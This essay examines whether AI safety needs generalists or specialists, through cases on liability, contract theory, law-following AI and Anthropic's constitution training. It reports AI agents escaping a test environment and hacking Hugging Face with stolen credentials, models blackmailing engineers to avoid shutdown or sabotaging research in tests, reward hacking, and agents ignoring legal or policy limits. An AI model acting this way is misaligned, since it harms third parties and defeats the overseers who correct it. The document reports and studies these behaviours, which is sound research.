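# Generalists and boundary-spanning researchers in interdisciplinary AI safety work

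## What generalists and boundary-spanning researchers do

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It draws on computer science, law, economics and philosophy, and many of its questions involve all four. People who work across these fields are usually called "generalists" or "boundary-spanning researchers", and they do quite different jobs.

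One such question is who is liable when an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on a computer with little supervision) breaks a law that its developer never told it to obey. This question arose in practice in July 2026, when two OpenAI models left the closed environment in which the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, and that there is no indication that anyone directed them to break in. Hugging Face said it would not sue for the time being, but a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and the state of California sued in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the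 Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

A lawyer would first ask which rule applies. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that if a human employee had broken in, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's conduct. It is unclear whether courts will extend that rule to software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not "agents" under the common law. Criminal law is also hard to apply, since the main US hacking statute covers people who "knowingly" enter a computer without authorisation. That leaves civil suits, where some lawyers favour strict liability (the developer pays for the harm however careful it was) and others favour negligence (it pays only if it took too little care). In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor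 Ryan Calo generally doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

Negligence depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen and which precautions it had available, and a lawyer needs a computer scientist to find that out. Computer scientists also know what evidence a model leaves behind. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a court could use a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem, much as it would use a person's written account of their actions and reasons. Drawing on the technical literature, they caution that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

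Whether a machine can intend anything is a philosophical question. O'Keefe and colleagues favour a functional answer, in which an intention is at least largely a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end. An agent could have such a plan or disposition without having any experiences. Philosophers have also described a "responsibility gap". If an agent uses criminal means to carry out a harmless instruction, it seems unjust to fully blame whoever gave the instruction, and there may be nobody else to blame.

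Economists ask what each liability rule would lead companies to do. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, gives a reason to doubt that these rules will make AI companies safer. The companies carry insurance against claims by third parties, so liability makes them safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or get their clients to reduce it. Insurers do not seem to have done either in cybersecurity. If the same holds for AI, the choice between strict liability and negligence may matter less than the lawyers suppose, because careful and careless firms would pay similar premiums under either rule.

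A report with one chapter from each of these experts would be *multidisciplinary*, because the disciplines would sit side by side and none would have to change. *Interdisciplinary* research integrates ideas or methods from two or more disciplines. For example, the proposal about chains of thought by O'Keefe and colleagues combines the courts' practice of inferring intent from outward signs with a machine-learning technique and a philosophical account of intention, and it would not work without all three. All four authors hold posts in law or at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, so integration does not require one author per discipline.

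Statistical studies often don't separate multidisciplinary from interdisciplinary work. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), a study of biomedical careers, calls the differences between them important but counts all boundary-crossing research together. Its results therefore apply to research that draws on several disciplines, whether or not it integrates them.

### Three meanings of "generalist"

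A *generalist researcher* has experience in several fields. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, a study of mathematicians, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili present this as a choice about how to use limited time. A generalist has, by definition, less expertise in each field than a specialist who has the same total experience but spends it all in one narrow field. Most people fall between the two.

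Who counts as a generalist depends on how fields are defined. The generalists in that study are pure mathematicians who publish in more than one branch of pure mathematics, but a lawyer would call them all specialists. The term is similarly ambiguous in AI safety, where it could mean someone who moves between two kinds of machine-learning research or someone with serious training in both machine learning and law.

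A *boundary-spanning researcher* shares knowledge or arranges collaboration between groups that otherwise have little contact. The researcher needs some understanding of what each group cares about, but may be an expert in only one field.

AI safety groups also use "generalist" for an *organiser*, meaning a programme manager, founder, recruiter or chief of staff who does no research. Some people in the field think organisers are harder to find than researchers.

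A person can fill any one of these roles without filling the others. A scholar with degrees in law and computer science who writes alone, for other lawyers, is a generalist researcher but does not connect people across fields. A machine-learning specialist who knows little law can span the boundary by taking test results to legal scholars and writing a paper with them. Whoever drew up the guest list for the Cambridge workshop may have brought lawyers and programmers together without publishing anything. A recruiter who hires only machine-learning engineers is an organiser but does not span a boundary.

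The roles overlap in practice. Teodoridis and colleagues note that people who want to combine ideas from different fields have to build contacts in each, so generalist researchers will often be boundary-spanners too. But evidence about one role is weak evidence about another. For example, how well generalist mathematicians publish has little bearing on whether AI safety needs more programme managers.

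### How AI safety came to draw on several disciplines

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bostrom argued that superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that work on aligning it with human values has to come first. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also shaped the field by treating the reduction of existential risk as a moral priority.

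*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned these worries into a research agenda for machine learning. It set out five problems:

- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people cannot check everything it does
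- safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without causing disasters
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behaviour in situations unlike those in training

Roytburg and Miller link several of these problems to the older philosophical arguments. Side effects correspond to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Restating the arguments this way probably let a wider range of people contribute, since an engineer can run an experiment on reward hacking without having a view on superintelligence.

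Researchers brought economic ideas into AI safety through the question of how to get a system to do what its designers want. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with mapping alignment onto the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when their interests differ from yours and you cannot watch everything they do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also used the theory of incomplete contracts. An objective written for an AI system, like a contract, cannot cover every situation that may arise.

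Legal scholars were writing about artificial agents before 2016, but much of their work assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. Language models that can read a statute in ordinary English removed that obstacle, so O'Keefe and colleagues could propose that agents follow the law as written. O'Keefe first published the idea informally, in posts he collected in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. The full version appeared in a law review in 2025. Participants in the Cambridge workshop that August also drew on social science. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, which matters to anyone designing an agent that strictly follows every rule.

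AI ethics developed separately from AI safety, as a research community that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller trace it to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the study of how technology and society shape each other). When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its designers specified the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to see the system as a product of social arrangements that builds in old inequalities and spreads them. Ethics researchers also ask whose values an "aligned" system would serve, and their remedies include regulation and giving affected people a say in design.

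The AI safety and AI ethics communities criticize each other. Critics of AI safety say its focus on speculative catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics say demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Roytburg and Miller take neither side and point to interests the communities share, though the two groups seldom write papers together. Both want to see inside opaque models, which ethics researchers call transparency and safety researchers call interpretability. Ethics researchers who study accountability also ask who should answer for harm an AI system does, which is the question the Hugging Face case raises.

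### Three ways to measure breadth

Claims about generalists need some way of telling who is one. Teodoridis and colleagues use a *diversification index*, which depends on how a person's papers divide among subfields. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the papers in each subfield, then

D = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A researcher whose papers are all in one subfield has a single share of 1, so the index is 1 − √1 = 0. An even split between two subfields gives 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.29. A little work in a second subfield raises the index only slightly, since nine papers in one and one in another give 0.09. The index never reaches 1. A perfectly even spread over the study's 33 subfields of pure mathematics would give 0.83. The broadest mathematician in the sample scored 0.53, about the same as an even split over four or five subfields.

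The study counts people who score above 0.290, the top tenth, as generalists and people who score exactly 0 as specialists. Someone who divides their work evenly between two subfields scores just above 0.290, so a generalist here need not be a polymath. The sample includes only people who published at least four papers in the 1980s, because a person with a single paper would score 0 whatever their interests.

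Applying the index to AI safety would be harder. Mathematics has an official catalogue that gives each paper a primary subject code. AI safety has nothing comparable, so whoever computes the index has to draw the boundaries between fields, and that choice can change the score. A researcher with half her papers in law and half in economics scores 0.29 if these are two fields, and 0 if both are classed as "governance". The index also does not account for how far apart fields are, so law and machine learning count as no more distant than two branches of algebra.

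Berkes and colleagues instead sort a paper's references into 14 broad disciplines, take the most common one as the paper's main discipline, and score the paper by the share of references that fall outside it. A paper on AI liability with 24 references to law, 10 to computer science and 6 to philosophy would have law as its main discipline and a score of 16/40 = 0.4, about the average for the biomedical papers in their data. A new researcher's score is the median score of the papers they published between five years before their doctorate and one year after it.

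This measure differs from the diversification index. Because it uses only 14 disciplines, a safety researcher who reads across every branch of machine learning could score close to 0, while the same person might rank as a generalist on an index built on subfields of machine learning. A reference list also reflects everyone who worked on the paper. Three specialists writing together can produce the same list as one author with broad knowledge, and each of them gets credit for breadth that only the team had.

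*Brokerage* describes a person's position among other researchers. Roytburg and Miller built a network from papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, in which each author is a point and a line joins any two who have written together. Most pairs of authors are connected by chains of co-authors, and a broker is someone who is on many of the shortest chains between two groups. For example, suppose ten safety researchers have all written with one another, ten ethics researchers have done the same, and one person from each group has written a single paper together. The shortest chains for all hundred pairings of a safety researcher with an ethics researcher run through those two people. Their one joint paper makes them both brokers, even if neither knows much about the other's field.

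In the real network, too, a small number of authors and papers account for most of the connections between safety and ethics. But the network covers only conference papers, so it leaves out preprints, and the author version also leaves out anyone with only one paper in the data. It would also exclude O'Keefe's forum posts, which brought an idea from AI safety into legal scholarship. All three measures miss organisers because each starts from a list of publications. Someone who introduces two future co-authors and finds them funding, but is not listed as an author, does not appear in the data.

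## The case for researchers who know several fields

Many new ideas combine old ones, often from fields whose members do not read each other's work. Contract lawyers who study franchise agreements and machine-learning researchers who train robots, for example, have little reason to read each other's papers. If both fields have been working on the same problem under different names, someone who knows both is the most likely to notice.

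Supporters add that only someone who understands both fields involved can pose certain problems well. Specialists can divide up the work on a question once somebody has asked it, but its wording limits what they will look for. An engineer whose robot breaks something will probably ask which penalty to add to its instructions. A scholar of contracts might ask why a human worker would not need that penalty in writing. Somebody has to understand a little of both fields to ask the scholar's question about the engineer's robot.

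This is hard to test in general, because people can describe almost any idea as a combination of earlier ones. AI safety's borrowings from economics, law and philosophy are more concrete. For each, we can check what the combination added and whether a generalist or several specialists made it.

### Incomplete contracts and reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers write a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. These numbers may not match what the designers want. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race.

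*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that economists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades in another form. An employer would ideally write a *complete contingent contract*, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every situation that could arise. Such a contract would align employer and worker perfectly, but nobody can write one. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has gaps. The parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

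Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and most of them have a counterpart in reward functions:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of everything that might happen | The designers cannot either, so the system causes side effects they did not foresee |
| Drafting more terms costs more than it seems worth | So does engineering for more cases |
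| A court could not observe or verify the event | No known technique can teach the system that part of the goal |
| The parties expect to renegotiate once they know more | The designers expect to revise the reward once they know more |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Researchers should therefore work out how to design rewards well even when the specification has gaps, as economists do with contracts.

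Human contracts work because courts and customs fill the gaps. Courts read *implied terms* into a contract, which are obligations that bind the parties although nobody wrote them down. Customs discourage people from exploiting gaps, since a worker who does so may lose her job, her reputation or her peace of mind. Both sides know this, so they are more willing to sign an incomplete contract.

A reward function has the same gaps, but no court or custom to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its designers reward it for each box it delivers. When the robot starts work, a vase of water is in its path.

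Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose the robot can deliver 60 boxes in an hour by going straight through the vase, or 50 by going round it, and the owner would give up 20 boxes to keep the vase whole. Let b be the number of boxes, and let v be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't. Then

robot's reward = b

value to the owner = b − 20v

Going through the vase earns the robot 60 instead of 50, so it goes through. The owner ends up with 60 − 20 = 40, and would have preferred 50.

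Now suppose the owner hires a person, pays her by the box and never mentions vases. She still walks around the vase, because in effect she is maximising b − cv, where c is everything she expects to lose by breaking it, from the cost of replacing it to her reputation. Any c above 10 is enough to change her route, so she needs only a rough idea of how other people will react.

The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would then need one for every other object the robot might break. A general penalty for disturbing things doesn't work well either, since moving boxes also disturbs things. The right penalty also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, a broken vase matters little, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

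So Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that the robot, like the hired worker, should predict which actions the people around it would condemn and count that against them when choosing what to do. A robot does not fear dismissal, so the penalty would have to be internal, somewhat like guilt or shame in people. This differs from teaching the robot its owner's preferences, because what a community condemns emerges from the behaviour of many people and may not match any one person's wishes.

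Another, less obvious lesson for engineers from contract theory is that strongly rewarding the easily measured part of a job can make people do the whole job worse when another part is hard to measure. Paying teachers by their students' test scores, for example, encourages them to neglect teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car might do better to weaken the reward for speed so that it doesn't outweigh the less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers. Someone whose only task was to improve the speed reward would be unlikely to think of weakening it.

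One objection is that contract theory might not apply to AI systems, because it is largely about conflicts of interest. Workers have interests of their own, whereas an AI system has only the goal its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict arises whenever the written reward differs from what the designers want. In the example above, the robot does better at 60 boxes and the owner does worse, and that conflict is enough to make the theory useful.

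The paper contains no experiments and presents its main proposal as a conjecture. Its contribution was to change the question. *Concrete Problems* had looked for better penalties, while the comparison with contracts leads researchers to ask where the missing terms could come from. I think this is reasonable evidence that knowing something about both fields helps people pose a problem.

It is weaker evidence that one person needs to know both fields. Hadfield-Menell worked in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, while Hadfield held posts in law and economics at the University of Southern California. Hadfield was already a generalist across law and economics, and in 1990 had published an article on franchising that tried to join economists' account of long-term contracts to lawyers' idea of implied terms. But the computer science presumably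 came mostly from Hadfield-Menell. Both belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, so an institution may also have helped.

### Designing AI systems to obey the law

Since 2018, language models have been trained on a large share of what people have written, including a good deal about breakages and blame, so predicting what people would condemn is probably no longer the robot's main obstacle. Getting the system to act on the prediction is harder. The law is a natural place to try this, because it is a public and fairly detailed record of what a society forbids.

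In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey attempts at *legal alignment*, which they define as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Ordinary regulation puts duties on the people who build and sell AI, whereas legal alignment changes how the system behaves. In its simplest form, a system would follow the rules that would bind a person in its place, so one that writes advertisements would not make fraudulent claims.

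Designers can also borrow from the law without using its rules. A system given a vague instruction such as "respect privacy" could interpret it as a judge might, by looking at similar past cases and the instruction's purpose. An AI assistant that handles someone's money could follow the principles that govern human agents, which sometimes require them to ask their employer for clarification.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose *law-following AI*, a demanding version of obedience to rules in which the agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them. An *intent-aligned* agent does what its user wants, which gives no protection if the user wants to commit a crime. A *value-aligned* agent also respects ethical limits, but the developer usually chooses them.

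Google ran into the difficulty with value alignment in early 2024. It had tried to make its Gemini image generator show a wider range of people, and it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many people worried that AI products reflected the politics of the companies' employees. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a company's values.

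Their plan would also require a new legal status, that of a "legal actor", which would give an agent duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether this is legally and technically workable, and cites Spanish law's category of entities without legal personality as a possible analogue.

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a website that hosts other people's pictures and articles. This work needs both a lawyer and an engineer. The lawyer has to work out what each licence allows and which country's copyright law applies, since the user, the servers and the photographers may all be in different countries. The lawyer also has to advise on how confident the agent should be before it copies something.

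An engineer then has to get these answers into the system. The options include:

- adding legal texts to the training data
- writing a rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task
- filtering what the agent produces
- giving the agent a tool that checks licences

A developer can edit a system prompt on the day a statute changes, while retraining a model is slower and more expensive. For most leading models, only the company's own staff can change the training.

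Kolt and colleagues address their advice on testing and technical changes mainly to AI researchers and their advice on institutions mainly to legal and governance researchers, but they expect the best projects to come from collaboration. Testing seems to need lawyers as much as engineers. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt told AI agents to collect data from a sample of 1,626 popular websites that explicitly prohibit automated collection. Most agents respected the prohibition less than 5% of the time. An engineer can count how often an agent collects the data anyway, but how much that score matters depends on the legal question of whether the agent breached a contract or a computer security law.

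*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports tests of AI agents against the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. The best model reached 70% compliance even when instructed to comply, and no model with publicly available weights exceeded 39%. Every model also violated its own maker's usage policy, at rates from 2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3. The testers designed the scenarios to be adversarial, so agents probably do better in ordinary use. Still, these models can read and discuss these laws, so the results fit the idea that acting on a rule is now harder for them than knowing it.

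Some questions need both fields, such as how an agent should decide what the law requires when the answer is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. This would seem natural to an American lawyer, because federal courts do much the same when they must apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled. An AI safety researcher would see a danger that an agent aiming for a favourable ruling could get one by hiding evidence or bribing the judge, which is a form of reward hacking.

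O'Keefe and colleagues answer with a principle from legal practice. A federal court should not base its prediction on the chance that a state judge takes bribes, and the agent's predictions should have a similar limit. Someone who knew only one of the two fields would struggle to get this far. Engineers still have to get an agent to respect the limit.

Another such question is how much power a single judge should have. If every law-following agent updated its behaviour after each ruling, one district judge with an unusual view could change what millions of agents do overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges should hear these cases first. Their suggestion draws on the fact that many copies of software can change at once, and on a procedure that Congress already uses for certain election cases.

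The legal scholars who wrote that article were familiar with AI. O'Keefe noted on his earlier forum posts that they did not represent OpenAI, which suggests he had ties to the company. The scholars also thank several AI safety researchers, including Dan Hendrycks and Richard Ngo, for comments. The article therefore looks like the work of lawyers who had learned a lot about alignment and had engineers to check it.

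The survey by Kolt and colleagues has 17 authors, including Hadfield, from institutions as different as the Institute for Law & AI and MIT's computer science laboratory. It cites Hadfield's paper with Hadfield-Menell for the parallel between law and alignment. Hernandez Delgado addressed both the legal and the technical sides of law-following AI in her own paper. Research on AI and law includes both individuals who work across fields and mixed teams, and the field is too new to tell which has done better.

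### Written values as training material

Kolt and colleagues describe obedience to the law as a lower bound. Plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and breaking the law is occasionally right. AI companies write their own documents on how their models should behave beyond obeying the law. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a "constitution". The 2023 version was a list of separate principles, some taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company published a much longer version that explains the reasons for its guidance.

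Anthropic credits Amanda Askell with writing most of the new text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of many sections. TechInformed describes Askell as an Anthropic philosopher.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) addresses the old ethical question of whether to rely on rules or judgment. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they fail in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions for especially dangerous cases and otherwise favours judgment.

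Part of the case for judgment over rules depends on how models learn. Training a model on even a narrow behaviour may change its broader picture of what it is. If a model learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this does the person no good, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about helping, and then act that way elsewhere. A philosopher who knew no machine learning could defend judgment over rules on other grounds, but could not make this argument.

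The constitution's order of priorities also draws an ethical conclusion from a technical premise. The constitution asks Claude to put supporting human oversight above its other ethical principles because training is imperfect. A model could have bad values without anyone intending it, and people need to be able to find and correct the mistake. The ordering does not rest on a belief that oversight matters more than being good.

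Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes how a Claude model uses the constitution to produce training material. The model writes documents about the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, and answers that fit it, and also ranks possible answers. Anthropic can then train later models on the results. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports evidence that models learn the text. Before Anthropic had published any such document, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training.

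In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves better if its training includes the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. They started from an earlier finding that models from several companies, when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They think Claude did this because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI systems behave, probably including a lot of science fiction.

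The main comparison measured how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with different kinds of extra training misbehaved in three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
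| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite based on the constitution | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers added instructions when the model wrote its answers, for example to think carefully about its role and act openly within established rules. They deleted those instructions before training on the answers, so that the model would learn to reason this way without them.

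In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the conversations look quite unlike the tests. Training on this data worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas, though the advice set was about a twenty-eighth the size. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like the tests can raise test scores without improving behaviour elsewhere, which is dangerous because it makes a problem harder to detect.

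Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice after drafting it, with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

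These are the only results in the three cases that measure whether borrowing from another field improved an AI system. But Anthropic was testing its own models on a small set of scenarios, and the researchers do not fully understand why some of the methods work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The experiments also did not compare the constitution with one written by people without philosophical training, so they support explaining reasons to a model but don't show how much it mattered that a philosopher wrote the reasons.

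Askell wrote *Teaching Claude Why* with ten others, including alignment researchers such as Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger. Chris Olah, known for interpretability research, contributed to both the constitution and the experiments. Askell had led a technical paper in 2021 on making language models helpful, honest and harmless, so she is more of a generalist than the title "philosopher" suggests. But she did not design and run these experiments alone, and her co-authors could not simply have adopted a ready-made philosophical theory.

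### One person or several

In all three cases, more than one person did the main work. The cases therefore count against the claim that a single person has to combine the ideas from different fields. They fit just as well with the view that AI safety should get specialists to work together.

The cases better support a more modest claim, that at least one contributor to each had already worked across a boundary. Hadfield had combined law with economics, O'Keefe had taken legal ideas to a forum for AI safety researchers, and Askell had published on training language models. Someone has to know enough about another field to notice a parallel and judge whether it is superficial. This may take much less than full expertise. For example, O'Keefe and colleagues needed to understand why an agent might not do what its developers intend, but they did not need to be able to train one.

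Specialists also made some of these combinations possible. Law-following AI depends on models that can read a statute, and machine-learning researchers built those models for other reasons. Anthropic's method needs a model good enough to write its own training material. More people with degrees in both law and computer science would probably not have produced either kind of model much sooner.

These three cases are also a biased sample, because all of them are well-known combinations that at least looked promising. Nobody has counted the analogies between AI and other fields that wasted a year of a researcher's time, and generalists may produce more of those too. A fairer test would compare broad and narrow researchers who faced similar opportunities, as a few studies of other sciences have done.

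For now, I think the cases support breadth most strongly at the start of a project. A research manager can hire an economist and an engineer to work on gaps in reward functions, but only after somebody has noticed that economists know something about such gaps. Once Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had described the parallel between reward functions and contracts, an economist who had never trained a robot could read the paper and suggest another result from contract theory to try.

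## The case for deep specialists, and how the two have compared

After someone notices that two fields share a problem, someone has to produce a result that experts will accept, which usually takes years of training in at least one of the fields. People who favour specialists think AI safety should recruit mainly for such training. The frontier of even a single field keeps getting harder to reach, and people who work outside their expertise make mistakes they are poorly equipped to notice.

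### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that because every researcher starts out knowing nothing, each generation has more to learn before it can reach the frontier of a field and add to it. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower area, which makes them depend on other people for the rest.

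The invention of the microprocessor shows what narrow expertise means in practice. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped to develop it, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones looked for the same pattern in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. He also used public records to find the ages of about 56,000 inventors, and found that the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which suggests they were becoming more specialised.

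He then compared fields, measuring how much there was to know in each by the number of earlier patents in the chain of citations behind each patent. Fields with more to know had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but those inventors were no older at their first patent. In his model, people choose a field partly for the income they expect from it, so few would enter one that demanded extra years of study for the same income. People therefore study for about as long in every field, and where there is more to know, each person learns a smaller part of it.

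These trends suggest that someone who tries to reach the frontier of two fields will either fall short in one or take unusually long. They do not show that specialists do better research than generalists, and Jones treats narrow expertise as a drawback because it reduces what any one person can do alone. In AI safety, most of what a researcher must learn comes from the older fields. A newcomer can read the main papers on reward hacking much sooner than they can learn contract law.

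### Confident mistakes

Partial knowledge of a field can be worse than none if it makes people confident. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the title phrase for experts who judge questions in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found it did not work.

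Experts are prone to this because success in their own field makes them confident, and they lack the knowledge of the other field that they would need to spot their mistakes. For example, a contract lawyer who had read no machine learning might trust a model's chain of thought as if it were a witness statement.

Ballantyne's point is awkward for AI safety because many of its questions are what he calls "hybridized", meaning a good answer needs evidence and skills from two or more fields. Almost any single expert who answers such a question is trespassing, including the specialist. A lawyer who writes about AI agents without knowing how developers train them trespasses at least as badly as someone half trained in both subjects, though the half-trained person may be slower to ask for help.

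Ballantyne's main advice is to be less confident, which still allows researchers to work outside their own field. A specialist can follow it by finding a colleague in the other field. The legal scholars who proposed law-following AI did something like this when they asked AI safety researchers for comments. Ballantyne's argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how often trespassers are wrong, so it supports checking with specialists more clearly than it supports becoming one.

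### Should social scientists change fields?

AI safety researchers have had a version of this argument. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that some proposals for aligning AI depend on facts about human psychology that machine-learning researchers are not trained to establish.

Their main example is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person, who may know much less than either, decides which was more truthful and useful. The method works only if people can usually tell a good argument from a misleading one. If judges tend to prefer confident speakers, or conclusions they already liked, the systems will learn to exploit that.

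Irving and Askell proposed studying the problem using only people, with two playing the AI systems and a third judging. Language models were then too weak to debate well. The hard parts are choosing suitable questions, recruiting judges and keeping the experimenter from influencing the result. Experimental psychologists spend years learning to do these things, so under this proposal they would contribute to AI safety by using the skills of their own field.

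Vael Gates gave different advice in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gates thought most social scientists interested in AI safety should move into technical research, governance or support roles. Someone with a doctorate in sociology who moved into technical research would leave behind most of what they had learned.

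One commenter with a background in computer science and law had helped the UK government with AI safety projects. Those teams usually included a few sociologists, whom the commenter had found extremely useful. The commenter said that policy work is short of people who know both a social science and enough about AI, but was less sure that purely technical safety research needs them. The commenter added that newcomers have trouble finding the existing openings because so much of AI policy depends on personal contacts.

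Irving and Askell may be right about what the field needs even if Gates is right about what most individuals should do. A psychologist needs a company or funder to pay for debate experiments, and a handful of such projects would not employ everyone who is interested. Language models can now act as the debaters, so the experiments need more machine learning than they did in 2019, although people still have to judge.

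The value of Gates's advice also depends on how well researchers do after leaving the field they trained in. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety, but there is a good deal of evidence from other sciences.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

A simple comparison of generalists and specialists would be misleading. Talented people may have more freedom to work in many areas, so their success might owe little to their breadth. Researchers also affect how fast their own field moves, which makes it hard to tell whether a fast-moving field helps generalists or specialists. Teodoridis and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying how the collapse of the Soviet Union affected mathematicians outside it.

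Soviet mathematics was excellent, but much of it was unknown abroad because the government restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with outsiders. From about 1989 it became available abroad all at once. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A colleague from the Soviet Union then told him that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

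The sudden arrival of this work mattered much more in some subfields than in others. Integral equations and Fourier analysis were the areas in which Soviet mathematicians had contributed most, and commutative algebra was at the bottom of the list. The study ranked all 33 subfields in this way and gave each mathematician an exposure score. If s₁ is the share of someone's papers in the top-ranked subfield, s₂ the share in the next, and so on, then

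exposure = s₁/1 + s₂/2 + … + s₃₃/33

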